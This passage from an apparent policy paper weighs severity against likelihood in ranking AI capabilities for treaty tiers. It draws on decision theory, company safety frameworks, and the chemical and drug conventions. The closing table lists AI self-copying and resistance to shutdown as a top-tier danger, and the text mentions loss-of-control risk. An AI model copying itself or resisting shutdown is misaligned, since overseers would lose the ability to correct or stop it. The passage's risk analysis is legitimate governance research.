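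Caputo and colleagues would reassess systems even after release because expected harm changes as attackers and safeguards change. A company can do that within weeks, but states would struggle to keep up if they had to agree on each change to a schedule.

### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest using likelihood without relying on it for every decision. They distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

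Under this proposal, a regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the steps from a capability to the harm and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and from then on testers measure only the capability.

Suppose a regulator will accept an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a deadly biological attack, and intelligence agencies think five groups a year would attempt one. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. Experts would have to judge how much laboratory help would raise it by that much, and that amount of help would be the threshold. If the agencies had counted 50 groups, the limit for each would be 1 in 500,000, and the threshold would have to be lower.

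Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits have several advantages. They put different dangers in the same units, so a company would notice if it were accepting a hundred times as much risk from hacking as from biology. A company that has fixed its limit in advance also can't decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Thresholds set without considering likelihood may be needlessly strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences.

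The main objection to using likelihood is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that no single person can steer the overall estimate. They still conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

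This arrangement is compatible with a severity-based schedule. Severity could determine which tier a kind of capability belongs to, and a rough estimate of likelihood could help determine how capable a system must be before the tier's duties apply.

### How far developers quantify risk

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to score the 12 safety frameworks that followed. In these frameworks, no company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none published probability or severity scores for its threat models.

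Several companies define the severity component of risk. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But neither says what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Meta lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent and says only that it hopes researchers will learn to quantify risks and benefits.

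Two companies come closer to using likelihood. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high". The chip maker Nvidia multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score. Stelling and colleagues found that neither company applies its ratings to step-by-step threat scenarios. When companies include numbers in their thresholds, they usually use them to describe ability rather than likelihood. OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

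The low marks partly reflect the choice of criteria, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators expect a stated probability. Three of the assessors also wrote the Oxford memo in favour of expected harm. A company that deliberately ranked by severity would lose marks for it. The team assessed only published commitments, so it would have missed any probabilities that companies estimate privately. But the finding that no framework states a tolerable probability doesn't depend on the scoring, since anyone can check the documents for one.

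A 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues found much the same. Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, which captures whether a harm is possible but often neglects attackers, defences and other circumstances that affect how likely it is. They also tend to judge each risk separately, and rarely say how they would add risks together or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model.

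Some estimates of likelihood are now numerical. OpenAI now says it estimates probabilities for most of its risk categories, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers split each attack into steps, estimate how the attack would go without AI, and use models' test scores to judge how much AI changes the odds at each step. Nobody has the historical data to do the same for loss of control, the risk whose ranking depends most on its probability.

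## Arguments for and against putting severity first

Supporters of severity-first ranking argue that capabilities should be ranked without probabilities because those probabilities are missing. Critics expect such a ranking to waste effort on unlikely disasters. The two sides often have different proposals in mind. One is the strict order described earlier, in which likelihood only breaks ties. The other gives severe harms extra weight but lets a large enough difference in likelihood reverse the ranking. Some of the arguments below support the strict order, while others support only extra weight.

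### Unknown odds and the maximin rule

People who know what might happen but not how likely it is can use a rule from decision theory called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006). Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who follows maximin chooses B.

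The rule gives poor advice in other cases. Suppose one option pays 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, to avoid losing a single unit in bad conditions. If good conditions have a 99% chance, the expected payoffs are 6.99 and 14.9, so the second option is far better. Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

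- nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's condition on likelihood requires only that probability estimates be insecure. AI meets it for loss of control, where historical data are missing, but less clearly for cyberattacks. The economist Milton Friedman argued that people always assign probabilities to outcomes, because their choices imply them. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) applies this to regulators, arguing that an official who allows or bans a technology is already acting on an estimate of its risks and would do better to work out that estimate openly. Sunstein replies that a choice reveals a person's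 guess without giving the guess any basis. His argument is stronger here, because a regulator's guess about loss of control would still be insecure.

But Sunstein also thinks total ignorance is rare. Officials may know that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, and sometimes a range is enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials don't need more information or maximin to conclude that they should adopt it.

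Of the conditions for using maximin, the one on gains fits AI least well. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But how much society loses depends on what the tier requires. Developers and users keep most of the gains if the tier requires outside testing and protection against theft, whereas a ban removes them. Maximin is therefore easier to defend as a reason for testing than for prohibition.

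Critics object that the condition makes the rule trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify paying a dollar to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein answers that regulators can compare payoffs even without probabilities. They can ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much they would give up to avoid the worse one. If the difference is a matter of life and death and they would give up little, maximin is attractive. If the worst cases are nearly equal and one option has a much better best case, regulators should take that option.

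Extinction clearly meets the condition on unacceptable outcomes, but voice-cloning fraud does not. The cautious option must also have an acceptable worst outcome, so maximin might not favour restricting a biology model if the restriction could leave the world without a vaccine in a pandemic. The last condition, realism, is the plausibility test assessors already apply when they choose a worst case.

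Maximin compares options, so using it to rank capabilities takes one more step. Suppose drafters can impose strict duties on either the laboratory model or the voice-cloning model, but not both. A pandemic is worse than a bad year of fraud, so under maximin they regulate the laboratory model regardless of how likely each harm is, which ranks its capability strictly above voice cloning.

Phillips-Robins points out that maximin gives no guidance when every available policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome. Tests and filters make an AI-assisted pandemic less likely without making it impossible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without them. A regulator who strictly followed maximin would have no reason to require them, and one who required them anyway would be taking likelihood into account. Maximin therefore supports a strict order only where a duty rules out the catastrophe,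 for example by stopping anyone from building the system.

Other writers doubt the rule more broadly. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that one rule matches people's intuitions about precaution, and finds that a handful of different practices from navigation match them better.

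People can also give worse outcomes more attention even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this attitude, risk avoidance, from dislike of unknown odds. The paper favours risk avoidance, and shows how either attitude can justify giving worst cases more attention without giving them all of it. The distinction matters for a treaty that lasts decades, because if unknown odds are the only reason to put severity first, the priority should fade as forecasts improve, whereas risk avoidance would justify keeping it.

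### Mistakes in the estimate itself

When experts do calculate a very low probability, their reasoning may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance only if the report's reasoning is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the reasoning is sound. The overall chance is then

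P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the report's own figure, and P(X|not A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong. Suppose the reasoning has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe would then have a 1-in-10,000 chance:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

The overall chance is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would barely change a risk of one in ten.

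The argument assumes that careful reasoning fails fairly often, and Ord and colleagues give good evidence for this. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Physicists' argument that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth had about 30 steps, and the collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in it.

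The argument also depends on the assumption that a mistake would lead the report to understate the risk. Critics can object that a mistake might equally have made the report too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues answer that an estimate of one in a billion is already so close to zero that nearly any correction would raise it. But correcting a flaw does not always reveal a greater risk. When two researchers repaired the flawed argument about the collider, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier limit of 2 in a billion.

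The size of the correction is mostly guesswork. Ord and colleagues' example assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong, which brings the total probability to just over one in a million. If that chance were 1 in a million instead, the total would be only two in a billion. No one has a reliable way to choose between the two assumptions, because they concern what happens when the best available theory is false.

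Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. An AI system that helps people make viruses does have a plausible mechanism for causing harm. For risks of this kind, Ord and colleagues recommend independent checks, because two separate arguments are less likely to both fail than a single argument is to fail.

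The possibility of model error is a reason to give rare catastrophes extra weight. In the earlier example, allowing for it would raise capability C from 8 expected deaths a year to about 800, moving it from last to first by expected harm. But this method still multiplies harm by probability, so it does not in general support ranking strictly by severity first. The two rules agree in one range. If nobody can justify a probability below one in ten million, all catastrophes with lower calculated odds are assigned roughly the same probability, and expected harm then ranks them by severity.

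### Fat tails

Height has thin tails, meaning that values far from the average are rare. No man is 20 feet tall, so measuring a thousand men gives a good idea of the tallest. Extreme values are much more common in quantities with fat tails. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in US share prices between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, whereas a thin-tailed distribution with the same average and spread would have produced a maximum of about 16%. Death tolls from pandemics also have fat tails.

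How much severe disasters matter depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly disasters become rarer as death tolls rise. If a disaster ten times as deadly is a hundred times as rare, each tenfold band of death tolls contributes a tenth as many expected deaths as the band below, and assessors can safely ignore the largest disasters. If it is only about three times as rare, each band contributes about three times as many as the band below, and the largest disasters account for most of the total. An accident record that contains none of them will then give far too low an average.

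Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presented what he called the dismal theorem. If people have too few observations to know how widely outcomes can vary, their forecasts should have fat tails even if the underlying process has thin ones. Weitzman also assumes that people are averse to risk, so each further loss hurts more as they approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, as the size of a possible disaster grows, its probability falls more slowly than its harm rises. The expected loss therefore has no upper limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give a usable answer.

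The economist William Nordhaus accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem, but his 2009 paper, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, finds that the necessary conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft of his identifies those conditions as fat tails combined with strong risk aversion. Phillips-Robins adds that human extinction sets a limit on losses, and that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible because people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things.

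Weitzman anticipated the objection that an analyst can always remove the infinity by setting a maximum loss. The answer then depends heavily on the maximum, and nobody knows how to choose it. The economist Antony Millner shows that some ways of adding up people's welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even though it is only finitely bad for each person. He proposes a method that reduces the influence of catastrophes. Corey Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision. People drafting a schedule of capability tiers would face the same disagreement.

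Deaths among people now alive can't exceed about 8 billion, so the expected loss from an AI disaster is finite unless drafters also count future generations. But nobody has yet seen a large enough sample of AI disasters to know whether one that kills a million people is ten times or a thousand times as likely as one that kills everyone. This uncertainty is a reason to give severe outcomes extra weight, but it doesn't establish how much. Weitzman wanted regulators to judge case by case, and warned against both abandoning cost-benefit analysis and applying it as usual.

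### Ruin

A gambler who loses everything cannot play the next round, however good its odds. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that, for this reason, societies should treat unrecoverable losses differently from all others. If an activity has a chance p of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how this chance grows over time.

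| Yearly chance of ruin | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Repeatedly taking a risk may be unreasonable even if taking it once seems reasonable. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

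The table also shows the weakness of that conclusion. Ruin is certain only over unlimited time, and only if the yearly chance never shrinks towards zero. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 a year and better safeguards halved it every year, the total chance would always stay below 2 in 10,000. At 1 in a billion a year, the accumulated risk is still tiny after 10,000 years. Taleb and colleagues accept that society can treat some risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. Accepting this means that the size of the probability matters.

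They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument faces the same objection as the dismal theorem, that people do not treat death or extinction as infinitely bad. It would also prevent assessors from ranking a 1-in-10 chance of extinction above a 1-in-a-trillion chance, because both would have infinite expected harm.

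Taleb and colleagues set limits on the argument that make it more useful for a treaty. They apply it only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, and accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits for other risks. They exclude nuclear power in small amounts because an accident stays local and engineers have studied the risks in detail. By this reasoning, an AI system that could help someone release a contagious virus might qualify, but one that could help with a nerve-agent attack on a single city would not.

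The ruin argument comes closest to supporting a strict order, but only between two classes. Every capability that plausibly leads to unrecoverable global harm would rank above every capability that does not. The argument gives no reason to rank a disaster with 100,000 deaths strictly above one with 200, since society recovers from both.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to cause an enormous disaster by magic if the person refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the victim gives it any chance of being real, the stranger can name a disaster so large that handing over the wallet has the better expected outcome. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny probabilities of vast stakes dictate a choice.

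Phillips-Robins describes a series of trades that makes fanaticism hard to reject. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After enough such trades, the preferred option almost certainly saves nobody. Anyone who rejects that result has to say which trade was a mistake, even though each one looks sensible by itself.

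The series of trades can continue indefinitely only if the stakes can grow without limit. If only people now alive count and each trade multiplies the lives saved by ten, the series reaches the whole population after about ten trades. If each trade lowers the chance of success by 1%, that chance is still about 90% at the end. Phillips-Robins cites a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction. At that figure, avoiding a 1-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth only $600,000. Other estimates are far higher, mostly because they count future people. With 10 quadrillion potential future lives at stake, the same chance means an expected loss of 10 million lives, so the problem with tiny chances returns.

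The fanaticism objection is often made against severity-first ranking, and it also applies to expected harm, because multiplying harm by probability lets a vast harm outweigh a tiny probability. An assessor who uses expected harm has one defence: assigning lower probabilities to more extravagant claims. Phillips-Robins notes that under some statistical models the probability should fall so fast that a bigger claimed payoff makes an option worth less. This defence doesn't work for a strict severity-first order, because lowering the probability doesn't change the ranking. Fanaticism is therefore a strong reason to reject a strict order without a minimum probability.

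### Precaution on both sides

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every choice, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal. One that demands long trials for new drugs leaves patients to die while they wait. Spending on safety can also cause deaths, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. At the low-end estimate he cites, of one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, a $200 million rule would cause nearly 30 deaths.

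AI regulators face the same difficulty. Phillips-Robins observes that AI might design cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity, and that research on new viruses might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. A rule against any action that could lead to catastrophe would forbid both doing the research and banning it, since either could end in a pandemic.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein criticized a version of the precautionary principle that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Taleb and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that crossing a road is also risky. They argue that a pedestrian's mistake kills one person and the harm does not spread, so the risk is no reason to stop crossing roads.

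Severity-first ranking lets drafters choose when the dangers are unequal, because they can compare the worst case of allowing a capability with the worst case of restricting it. When both are catastrophic, as with a biology model that might help someone start a pandemic or help scientists stop one, a strict severity ranking would not settle the choice, and drafters would need to know which outcome is more likely.

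Another rule, minimax regret, counts missed benefits. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome that another choice would have brought in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, while withholding it brings 0. The greatest possible regret is 10 from withholding the model and 100 from releasing it, so the rule favors withholding. If the benefit were 150, the greatest regret from withholding would be 150, and the rule would favor release. Maximin would favor withholding in both cases. Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities either, so not knowing the odds is not by itself a reason to ignore benefits. But it requires drafters to put numbers on harms and benefits, while maximin only requires them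 to identify the worst outcome.

### Frequent harms that lose attention and money

Strict priority for the worst cases can use up a regulator's budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards with probabilities of up to 90%. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the lesser hazards. An AI regulator with 100 inspectors could have the same problem. If ten capabilities had catastrophic worst cases and each needed ten inspectors, nobody would be left to deal with fraud or faulty medical software.

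A similar dispute appeared in the journal *Nature*, which published a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and later a letter replying that AI governance must also deal with long-term risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public assesses risk, lists both the editorial and the letter.

Supporters of severity-first ranking can answer that governments tend to give catastrophic harms too little weight. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that no public US regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of preventing pandemics, bioterrorist attacks or hostile AI. Voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster, whereas victims of fraud complain at once. A treaty also need not fund everything from one budget, since it can send inspectors to the top tier and leave fraud to the police and banks, who already deal with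 it.

That answer works for separate budgets but not for shared ones. Testers with the right skills are scarce, and so is ministers' time. Sunstein points to experiments on how people want to divide income. Most participants chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, rather than maximise the average alone or the position of the worst-off. A regulator could similarly reserve a fixed share of its staff for catastrophic capabilities and assign the rest by expected harm. This gives severe harms extra weight but abandons strict priority as a rule for spending.

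### Claims that are cheap to make and hard to refute

Catastrophes are easy to imagine, and no experiment can prove that one will never happen. Taleb and colleagues make this problem worse by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and demanding near-certainty that it is safe. They also reject a good safety record as evidence, because a player can survive several rounds of Russian roulette. They are right that a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters, but their standard leaves proponents almost no way to show that a technology is safe.

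One problem with putting severity first is that experts who agree on the importance of severe harm can still disagree about whether a particular harm is credible, as they did over genetically modified crops. Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that such crops could cause irreversible global harm and called for severe limits. Weitzman, who was also very worried about fat tails, had reached nearly the opposite view five years earlier. He reasoned that countless mutations had already arisen through evolution, so an artificial gene was unlikely to overrun wild plants. By 2024 Sunstein thought that genetically modified crops and nuclear power looked badly out of date as examples for maximin, and he took this as a warning about applying the rule to particular cases.

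Taleb and colleagues discuss the objection that their reasoning would make people act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They answer that the monster could harm only people near the lake. This answer rules out small dangers, but the plausibility test is still needed to rule out large imaginary ones, such as a monster that could destroy the world.

Interested parties can also exploit how easy it is to claim severe harm. Sunstein says that European farmers invoked precaution to hold back American competitors who used genetically modified crops. A leading AI company could likewise describe a rival's model as catastrophic. Drafters can make such claims harder to make by requiring claimants to describe a detailed pathway to the harm and, where possible, to specify a test result that would remove the capability from the list. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk objectively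 while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other. These measures improve the evidence for a listing, but a severity-first ranking will always give people more reason to exaggerate the harm than the probability.

### Is a minimum probability arbitrary?

The usual compromise is to ignore harms below a minimum probability, which excludes Pascal's mugging and the most far-fetched claims. Weitzman calls such cut-offs "arbitrary and problematic" because they treat a small and uncertain probability as exactly zero. A cut-off may count one extinction risk and exclude another even when no expert could tell their probabilities apart.

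Model error makes this worse. Suppose the minimum probability is one in a million. One corrected figure for the one-in-a-billion report, one in ten million, falls below that minimum. The other, just over one in a million, puts the same catastrophe in the top tier, so the result depends on a guess that nobody can check.

The result also depends on how assessors group the dangers, as the rocket-launch example showed. Splitting them by developer can matter as much as splitting them by pathway. If ten companies each run a model with a 1-in-5-million yearly chance of causing a pandemic, each is below a minimum of 1 in a million, but the combined chance is above it, at about 1 in 500,000. Drafters can prevent this by grouping all pathways and developers that could lead to the same kind of outcome, though they would still have to decide whether engineered flu and engineered smallpox count as the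 same kind.

Phillips-Robins raises a different objection, that once regulators need numbers to set a minimum probability, they might as well use them for a full cost-benefit analysis. This overstates what a minimum requires, because screening out improbable harms takes far less precision than calculating expected harm. He is right, though, that a sensible minimum might vary with the danger. A fixed one is arbitrary, since it seems reasonable to ignore a 1-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths but not the same chance of extinction. But if the minimum falls in exact proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes a limit on expected deaths, and severity no longer has priority.

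Many arbitrary legal lines, such as speed limits and voting ages, work well enough because little depends on being just above or just below them. Drafters could make a minimum probability work the same way by moving a capability down one tier, instead of removing it from the schedule, when the probability of its worst case falls below the minimum. Some duties, such as reporting and regular review, would still apply, so a mistaken estimate would do less damage. When estimates fall on both sides of the minimum, drafters should choose the tier by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. If the higher tier requires only testing, listing the capability there is a precaution that adds little burden, but if it requires a ban, drafters should want stronger evidence.

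## Commercial value and legitimate use

The burden of listing a capability depends on how many people use it for harmless ends. None of the harm-based ranking rules compared so far accounts for this. The states that wrote the chemical and drug treaties did, by making usefulness one of the tests for where an item is placed.

### The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the convention. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the treaty's guidelines for placing a chemical on one of three schedules. States must consider every guideline, but a chemical doesn't have to meet all of them.

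To decide whether a chemical belongs on Schedule 1, states consider whether anyone has developed, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. They also consider whether it poses a high risk because it is toxic enough to be used as a weapon, closely resembles a chemical already on the schedule, or needs only one more step to become a weapon. Finally, they consider whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming and medicine. Sarin, the nerve agent a cult released on the Tokyo underground in 1995, meets all three criteria.

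The guidelines for Schedules 2 and 3 also combine danger with usefulness, but the wording gets weaker at each step.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics |
| Risk to the convention's aims | "High risk" | "Significant risk" | "Risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" | "Might" |
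| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |
| Main duty for the example | A state may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together | Plants declare more than 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 | Plants declare more than 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |

The Schedule 3 figures come from India's national authority for the convention, NACWC.

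Phosgene caused most of the deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War. Hydrogen cyanide, which the Nazis used to murder around a million people, is on the same schedule as phosgene. Thiodiglycol is not very poisonous in itself, yet plants have to declare it at a thirtieth of the quantity that applies to those two chemicals. A ranking by severity alone would move phosgene up, probably into the same tier as sarin, because a large release of either in a city could kill thousands.

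American industry needs about 2.4 million tonnes of phosgene a year, mainly to make plastics and foams. A limit of one tonne per country would close the factories that use it.

The lighter duties are tolerable for two reasons. First, the schedules determine what inspectors check, but the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chlorine, which is on no schedule. Second, armies used phosgene in bulk. In December 1915, German troops near Ypres released about 4,000 cylinders of it, mixed with chlorine. Inspectors who visit only large plants could still notice preparations on that scale, though they would miss a small group with a few kilograms.

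### Drugs, harm and medical usefulness

Under the UN's 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses how seriously the abuse of a drug threatens public health and how useful the drug is in medicine. States on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote on where to list it. Under WHO's guidance, Schedule I is for drugs with an especially serious risk and very limited medical use, such as LSD. Schedules II and III both cover drugs with a "substantial" risk and differ only in that Schedule III drugs are more useful in medicine, so a ranking based on severity alone would merge the two schedules.

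An older treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, reserves its strictest list for drugs that are especially liable to abuse and whose dangers are not offset by substantial medical advantages that other drugs lack. A benefit that a safer drug could provide therefore doesn't count in a dangerous drug's favor. Heroin is on this list. Cannabis was too until December 2020, when states voted 27 to 25 to follow WHO's advice and remove it. The narrow vote suggests that states can disagree about usefulness even when they have medical evidence.

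These conventions deal mostly with harms that occur often and separately, so officials can learn from hospital and death records. A mistaken listing can lead to many deaths, but states can see the results and correct it. They would not have that chance with AI capabilities whose worst case is a single global disaster.

### AI tiers modelled on drug classes

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes tiers for AI "akin to the five-tier U.S. classification of drugs". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, would set a system's tier by counting how many of three traits it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

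A system with none of the traits would face no requirements. A system with one trait would need safety audits before release. With two, the developer would have to register the training and show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. With all three, regulators would have to approve a safety plan before training and see mathematical proof that people can control the system. Systems that use more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second when running, would fall in the highest tier and be prohibited until states agreed otherwise.

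American drug law also takes into account whether a drug has an accepted medical use. Fentanyl is involved in tens of thousands of American deaths a year, but it is in the second-strictest class because doctors use it as an anaesthetic and painkiller. LSD, which kills almost nobody, has long been in the strictest class. The institute's tiers have no equivalent test, so systems with the same traits get the same duties, however useful they are.

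The institute responds that society can get almost all the benefits from "Tool AI", which people can control with assurance that matches its tier. It cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped researchers develop medicines. This argument resembles the 1961 convention's comparison with alternatives, since benefits that a safer system can provide do little to justify a dangerous one. But the institute applies the reasoning to all advanced AI at once, while WHO examines each drug separately.

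The tiers don't follow severity either. AlphaFold is in the second-lowest tier because it is highly intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. A narrow system that designed dangerous viruses with equal skill would be in the same tier, which requires an audit before release but nothing during training.

### One ability for attackers and defenders

Chemists can often separate danger from usefulness by choosing a different molecule. Industry doesn't need sarin, and phosgene, which is made and sold commercially, is a different substance. With many AI capabilities, the useful act and the dangerous one are nearly the same. A model that can find flaws in a web browser can help the browser's maker fix them or help a thief exploit them.

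AI models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Microsoft uses this ability heavily for defense. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In November it fixed another 1,093, bringing the year's total to over 5,100; a year earlier, it was fixing about 100 a month (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. Attackers were already exploiting one of the November flaws, in the email program Outlook, which a researcher had found with Anthropic's model Claude (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*).

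Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, often depend on volunteers and have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws its models find in open-source software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
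| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because the projects asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic says human review limits how quickly it can report flaws.

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with 15 added since early September while the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to its strongest flaw-finding models. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to what each figure counts. VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers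 have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products.

VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so each has a reason to prefer its own count. Even by the higher count, thousands of reported flaws remain open. Some of the delay is unavoidable because many reports are recent and fixes take time. Some reports are wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess nine.

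Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen's own team runs a much smaller AI search that tests every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The capability's value therefore depends heavily on how many people are available to check findings and write fixes. An attacker needs only one open flaw, so defenders also have to get the fixes installed.

### Two ways to put usefulness into the tiers

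Drafters could copy the chemical and drug treaties and use adjusted tiers, in which wide legitimate use can move a capability down a tier. They could instead use fixed tiers, in which severity alone sets the tier and usefulness can affect the duties within it, for instance by letting vetted users obtain a licence.

| Capability | Adjusted tiers | Fixed tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding laboratory work on viruses | Middle, because drug and vaccine makers need it | Top, with licences for vetted laboratories |
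| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Middle, because defenders need it | Top, with licences for security teams |
| Copying itself and resisting shutdown | Top, because almost nobody needs it | Top, with licences only for safety research |
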